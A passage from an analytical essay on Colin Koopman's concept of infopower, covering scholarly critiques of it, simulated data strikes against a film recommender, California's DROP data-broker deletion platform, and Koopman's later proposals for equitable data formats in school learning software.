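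Gamez agrees that critics should look beyond algorithms, but he doubts that fastening is a new kind of power. He notes that email has changed how people communicate and deal with authority, yet nobody needs a concept of "mailpower". In Foucault's work, a kind of power involves its own way of knowing and its own kind of self. Gamez sees no new kind of self in fastening, since all social life supplies people with ready-made categories. D'Cruz admires the book but finds little reason to accept Koopman's claim that data have produced a new "episteme", Foucault's term for the conditions that determine what can count as knowledge in a given period.

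Gamez argues instead that the power of data is a continuation of biopower. Koopman takes biopower to act on populations as living organisms. Gamez replies that Foucault's later lectures extended the idea to individuals and to the management of risk. He draws on the historian Daniel Bouk, who showed that American insurers developed many of the techniques for describing individuals in numbers. On this view, companies now collect all the data they can to rank people by risk and profit from the ranking.

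Redlining fits Gamez's account well, because the FHA was an insurer and rated locations as part of assessing risk. Birth certificates fit it less well, because a clerk who checks a name and a date of birth is not calculating a risk, yet the applicant can't proceed without the certificate. Gamez also has to stretch biopower from the health of populations to the satisfaction of individual preferences. Even if "infopower" is an unnecessary concept, a concept of biopower broad enough to cover all of this may not distinguish enough.

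Jennifer Forestal raised the most damaging objection in the Syndicate symposium. Koopman had written that a format, unlike a sovereign, does not forbid anything, and that people who don't fit are free to try again or go their own way. Forestal answered with two cases that look like prohibitions, even if nobody intended them to be. In August 2020 the University of Virginia required students to test negative for the coronavirus before returning, but the website for ordering the test omitted several states, including Rhode Island and New Jersey. And until 2016 the Common Application, a form that many US colleges share, did not let applicants continue until they had selected "male" or "female".

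Koopman conceded the resemblance but said the two powers work by different means. Sovereign power ultimately rests on physical force, whereas infopower specifies the shape that data must take. He added that officials with clipboards carried out redlining with relatively little violence. He wants separate concepts so that scholars can study how the two powers combine. That is a good reason to keep the distinction, but it weakens his independent argument. The Virginia website could keep people off campus only because the university had made the test a condition of return and could turn students away.

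## How to resist: from withholding data to redesigning formats

At the end of his essay in The New Inquiry, Koopman writes that every form of power has its vulnerabilities, and that people could resist infopower by "shutting off the data feed that supplies the algorithm." Snowden hoped that the world would say no to surveillance, but Koopman suspects that saying no to the watchtower is not yet saying no to the algorithm. He doubts that many people know how to stop producing data, or would dare to, since they have come to define themselves by it.

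In one sense the claim is trivially true, because an algorithm without data computes nothing. It is harder to say who controls the data an algorithm receives. AT&T gave the NSA call records in bulk, and a customer could have kept hers out only by not using the phone. Koopman also wants people to take more care of their data, learn how so much of it is produced and develop policies for it, but he doesn't name any. He worked on that gap over the next ten years. In the meantime, others tested what happens when people withhold or delete their data.

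### Data strikes

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated a protest by users of a film recommendation service. They distinguish a data strike, in which people keep using a service but delete their data and supply no more, from a boycott, in which people leave and take their data with them.

The researchers used real star ratings from the MovieLens service. The smaller dataset has a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, and the larger has 20 times as many ratings. In each run they removed some users' ratings, trained a standard algorithm on the rest and had it predict ratings it had not seen. If a user had given at least four stars to ten of the films in this unseen set, the researchers took the ten films the algorithm ranked highest for her and counted how many she had liked. The score is the share of all users' favourites that the algorithm found in this way.

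With everyone's data, the algorithm scored 77.4% on the smaller dataset. Ranking the films by their average rating scored only 1.4 percentage points lower, so personalisation added only that much. A strike by 30% of users cut the algorithm's score to 76.7%, removing about half of that gain. Vincent and colleagues argue that such margins matter commercially, and cite a figure of $1 billion in revenue for Netflix.

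| Effect of a 30% strike | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by those who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Strikers automatically lose their personalised recommendations, because the system no longer has data on them. They are 30% of the users, so this alone accounts for most of the 37% on the larger dataset. The other users on that dataset are barely affected, because many of the remaining ratings reflect the same tastes. They lost as much as their counterparts on the smaller dataset only when 77% of users went on strike. This counts against Koopman's claim, because the companies he has in mind hold far more data than MovieLens does.

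Vincent and colleagues call a 30% strike realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted or favoured products for political reasons. But those consumers acted on many different causes, while strikers would all have to act against the same company. When Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* covered the research, 30% of Netflix's subscribers was about 55 million.

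In a boycott, the company loses customers, but its algorithm works almost as well for those who stay. When 30% of users left, the score on the smaller dataset fell much further, to 53.9%, but nearly all of this drop occurs because the researchers count every film that a departed user would have liked as a miss. Losing 30% of the favourites in this way would lower the score to about 54.2% even if the recommendations stayed as good as before.

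Smaller groups can do more concentrated damage. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the score for the other horror fans fell by only a quarter of one per cent, but that was about seven times as much as the fall for everyone else. Such a strike mostly hurts people who resemble the strikers, which may make strikers harder to recruit.

The simulation also assumes that the company retrains its algorithm without the strikers' ratings. A real company could delete the ratings but keep a model that had already learned from them. *Data Leverage* (2020) says the success of deletion strikes depends on whether regulators can force companies to retrain or delete such models. In a follow-up, *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*, Vincent and Hecht proposed that users give their data to a competitor. That might win users concessions, but it redirects the flow of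 data instead of stopping it.

All of this applies to companies that do worse when they know less about their users. A lender who finds no record of an applicant can turn her down, and then she is the one harmed by withholding her data.

### California's deletion platform

On 1 January 2026 California opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered data broker. Brokers gather and sell information about people who did not give it to them directly. Before the platform opened, few people sent them deletion requests. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that 145 brokers told the state they had received none, and another 130 had received fewer than 100.

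*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), by the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, explains the procedure. A user enters details such as her email address and phone number, and can add her car's identification number or her phone's advertising ID. The platform hashes each entry, turning it into a scrambled code that is always the same for the same entry. Brokers standardise their own records in the same way, hash them and look for matches. Since 1 August they have had to delete any matching data every 45 days, including data they later collect about the same person.

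Even to leave data brokers' databases, a person has to describe herself in fields that match theirs. If her details match several people, a broker may keep the data but must stop selling or sharing it.

About 325,000 people had signed up by July 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that the total had passed 600,000 by 24 November, and that brokers had made an average of more than 200 deletions per person. As of early October, 70% of users had had their data deleted by at least 100 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). This partly answers Koopman's question about who knows how to say no. Many people will say no if it takes them ten minutes, although 600,000 is only about 1.5% of Californians.

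The figures also rely on what brokers report about themselves. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy company's blog, notes that independent audits start only in 2028, and that brokers are allowed to keep data in backups until they restore or use those backups. The law also exempts public records and anything that people gave a broker directly.

Above all, the platform affects the trade in data but not most of the original collection, so a shop or an app can go on recording its own customers. A customer can separately ask a business to delete her data, but until 1 January 2027 the business may keep whatever it obtained about her from third parties. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes the new law that closes this gap.

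### What other people's data give away

A database can list someone as single even if she has never said whether she is. Suppose a company knows the relationship status of 100,000 people who like a certain page, and 60,000 of them are single. It can then guess, with 60% confidence, that the next person who likes the page is single. If one of the 100,000 deletes her record, that figure changes by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

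A writer in The New York Review of Books tried an algorithm of this kind, from a research group called the Psychometrics Centre, on their own Facebook likes. It classified the writer as single because they had liked the environmental group 350.org, whose founder had been the writer's partner for thirty years. A company that bought this mistaken guess might well act on it.

If the writer had liked nothing, the algorithm would have had no data to use, so individual refusal does achieve something. But other people can supply the missing information. Joy (2024), in *What Will Happen to Your Data?*, notes that anyone who sends DNA to a testing company effectively sends their relatives' DNA as well. Koopman's own NSA example also suggests that a reader could not escape just by shutting off her own feed, because the agency could draw conclusions about her from who else had read his article.

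*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) draws the general conclusion that individuals cannot influence systems with this much data unless they act together. Proposals for data unions, which would bargain with platforms on users' behalf, start from the same problem. Refusal therefore needs organisers and probably laws, which brings it close to the "policies and practices" that Koopman mentioned in passing in 2015.

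### From refusal to design

Koopman returned to the subject in 2018 with another New York Times column, *How Democracy Can Survive Big Data*. Newspapers had just reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had harvested the data of 50 million Facebook users. The University of Oregon's *Data ethics needed to protect democracy, prof writes in op-ed* recounts that he called for new rules on privacy and on bias in algorithms. He also wanted high schools and colleges to prepare students to think about the ethics of the technologies they might one day build. He wrote that Mark Zuckerberg's promise to protect users better was "like lashing a rope around the cracking foundation of a building". Koopman wanted "data ethics by design", with ethics built in from the start.

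None of these remedies requires anyone to withhold data. But the phrase "by design" does not specify what a designer should aim for, and a company could apply it to almost any checklist.

Koopman was more definite about the aim in *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*, a New York Times interview with David Marchese that the University of Oregon dates to 20 March 2023. Marchese objected that people can't just opt out of data systems. Koopman agreed that these systems are obligatory for the average person, which is why he thinks liberty is only half of the problem. Besides asking how a database restricts their freedom, people should also ask whom it puts at a disadvantage, because anything that everyone must use can make people unequal, as redlining did. Withholding data answers at best the question about freedom, since a person who stays out of a credit database doesn't change it for everyone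 who needs a loan.

He also softens his 2014 claim that information constitutes who a person is. He now says that "you are your data, too", alongside body and mind.

In the interview, Koopman prefers to start reform with formats because most people find algorithms too difficult to engage with. Anyone can debate whether a database should record race, or which options a gender menu should offer, and the right answer might differ between a school and a hospital. For enforcement, he points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines even though few citizens understand pharmacology. He sees nothing about data technology that makes it different.

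Koopman is right that a drop-down menu is easier to discuss than a machine-learning model. Yet people can't judge a format just by reading it. A race field lets a lender discriminate but also lets a regulator detect the discrimination, so the debate has to cover how the entry is used. Users also never see many of the fields that matter, such as a log of how long they paused over each video. Citizens can debate those fields only if someone makes companies disclose them.

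### Equal entry

Koopman (2025) developed the point about equality into a theory in *Data Equals: Democratic Equality and Technological Hierarchy* (University of Chicago Press). He thinks equal treatment requires both "fair processing", which means that a data system's algorithm applies the same standard to everyone's data, and "equitable entry", which means that people come into the system on equal terms. He criticizes the idea that fair processing alone is enough. The two requirements roughly match his division of data systems into algorithms and formats.

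A lender with no field for rent payments could run the same formula on every applicant and still treat a tenant unequally. Koopman is also concerned about people who are harmed because they cannot get into databases that confirm a right to work or to receive state assistance. This position is very different from that of the 2015 essay. Withholding data can also conflict with redesigning formats, since the tenant gets equal treatment only if the lender collects more data about her.

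Koopman's main case comes from schools. Personalised learning software keeps a "learner model", a stored description of each student, and uses it to choose what the student does next. Koopman examines these models through "format anatomy", his method of breaking a data system down into its fields and identifying the assumptions behind them. In *Becoming Data Equals*, a review of the book, Botes (2026) mentions grades, test scores and platform activity logs as data in these models, along with "learning styles", a category with a much weaker scientific basis than its use in the software suggests.

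Each of these fields describes one student. Koopman calls this "discretization", the assumption that learners are separate units. He sketches an alternative that would record what happens between students, and calls it "synechistic", after the pragmatist Charles Peirce's word for continuity. Such a format might record that Maya explained fractions to Tom, who then corrected his answer. The collaborative fields below are one way to fill in the details.

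| | Learner model | Collaborative format |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of each record | One student | One exchange or shared task |
| Fields | Grades, test scores, activity logs, learning style | Who took part, who explained what, how the answer changed |
| Record of the fractions lesson | Tom: correct. Maya: slow on her own exercise | Maya explained a step, then Tom revised his answer |
| What the software can suggest | The next exercise for Tom | A partner or a joint task |

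Software that has only the learner model cannot detect that Maya helped, however good its algorithm is. Koopman adds that such models can widen existing gaps. A student with low past scores may get easier exercises and so have no chance to show she could do harder ones. Her next scores then go back into the model as evidence that it was right.

In *Artificing intelligence*, Koopman (2025) traces the history of test scores of this kind. Without disputing that AI is intelligent, he argues that psychologists such as Lewis Terman, who spread intelligence testing through American schools in the 1920s, designed their tests to measure intelligence apart from moral traits. In his view, this made Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence viable in the 1950s and helps explain how today's systems can pass intelligence tests and still produce discriminatory results. The history makes this combination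 of intelligence and discrimination less surprising, but biased training data alone could produce it.

Botes admires *Data Equals* but finds its practical criteria thin. She thinks many schools will need a mixture of individual support and collaboration, and she asks what would distinguish an egalitarian system from a platform that merely relabels familiar surveillance as participatory. The fractions lesson supports her concern. The collaborative format records more about Maya and Tom than the learner model did, including whom they talk to, and a school could easily count each student's explanations and rank the class by the total. Koopman would presumably reject that use, but the format does not prevent it. To judge such a product, schools would at least need to see its fields. Trade secrecy, one of the legal protections for technology firms that Koopman criticises in the book, can prevent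 them from doing so.
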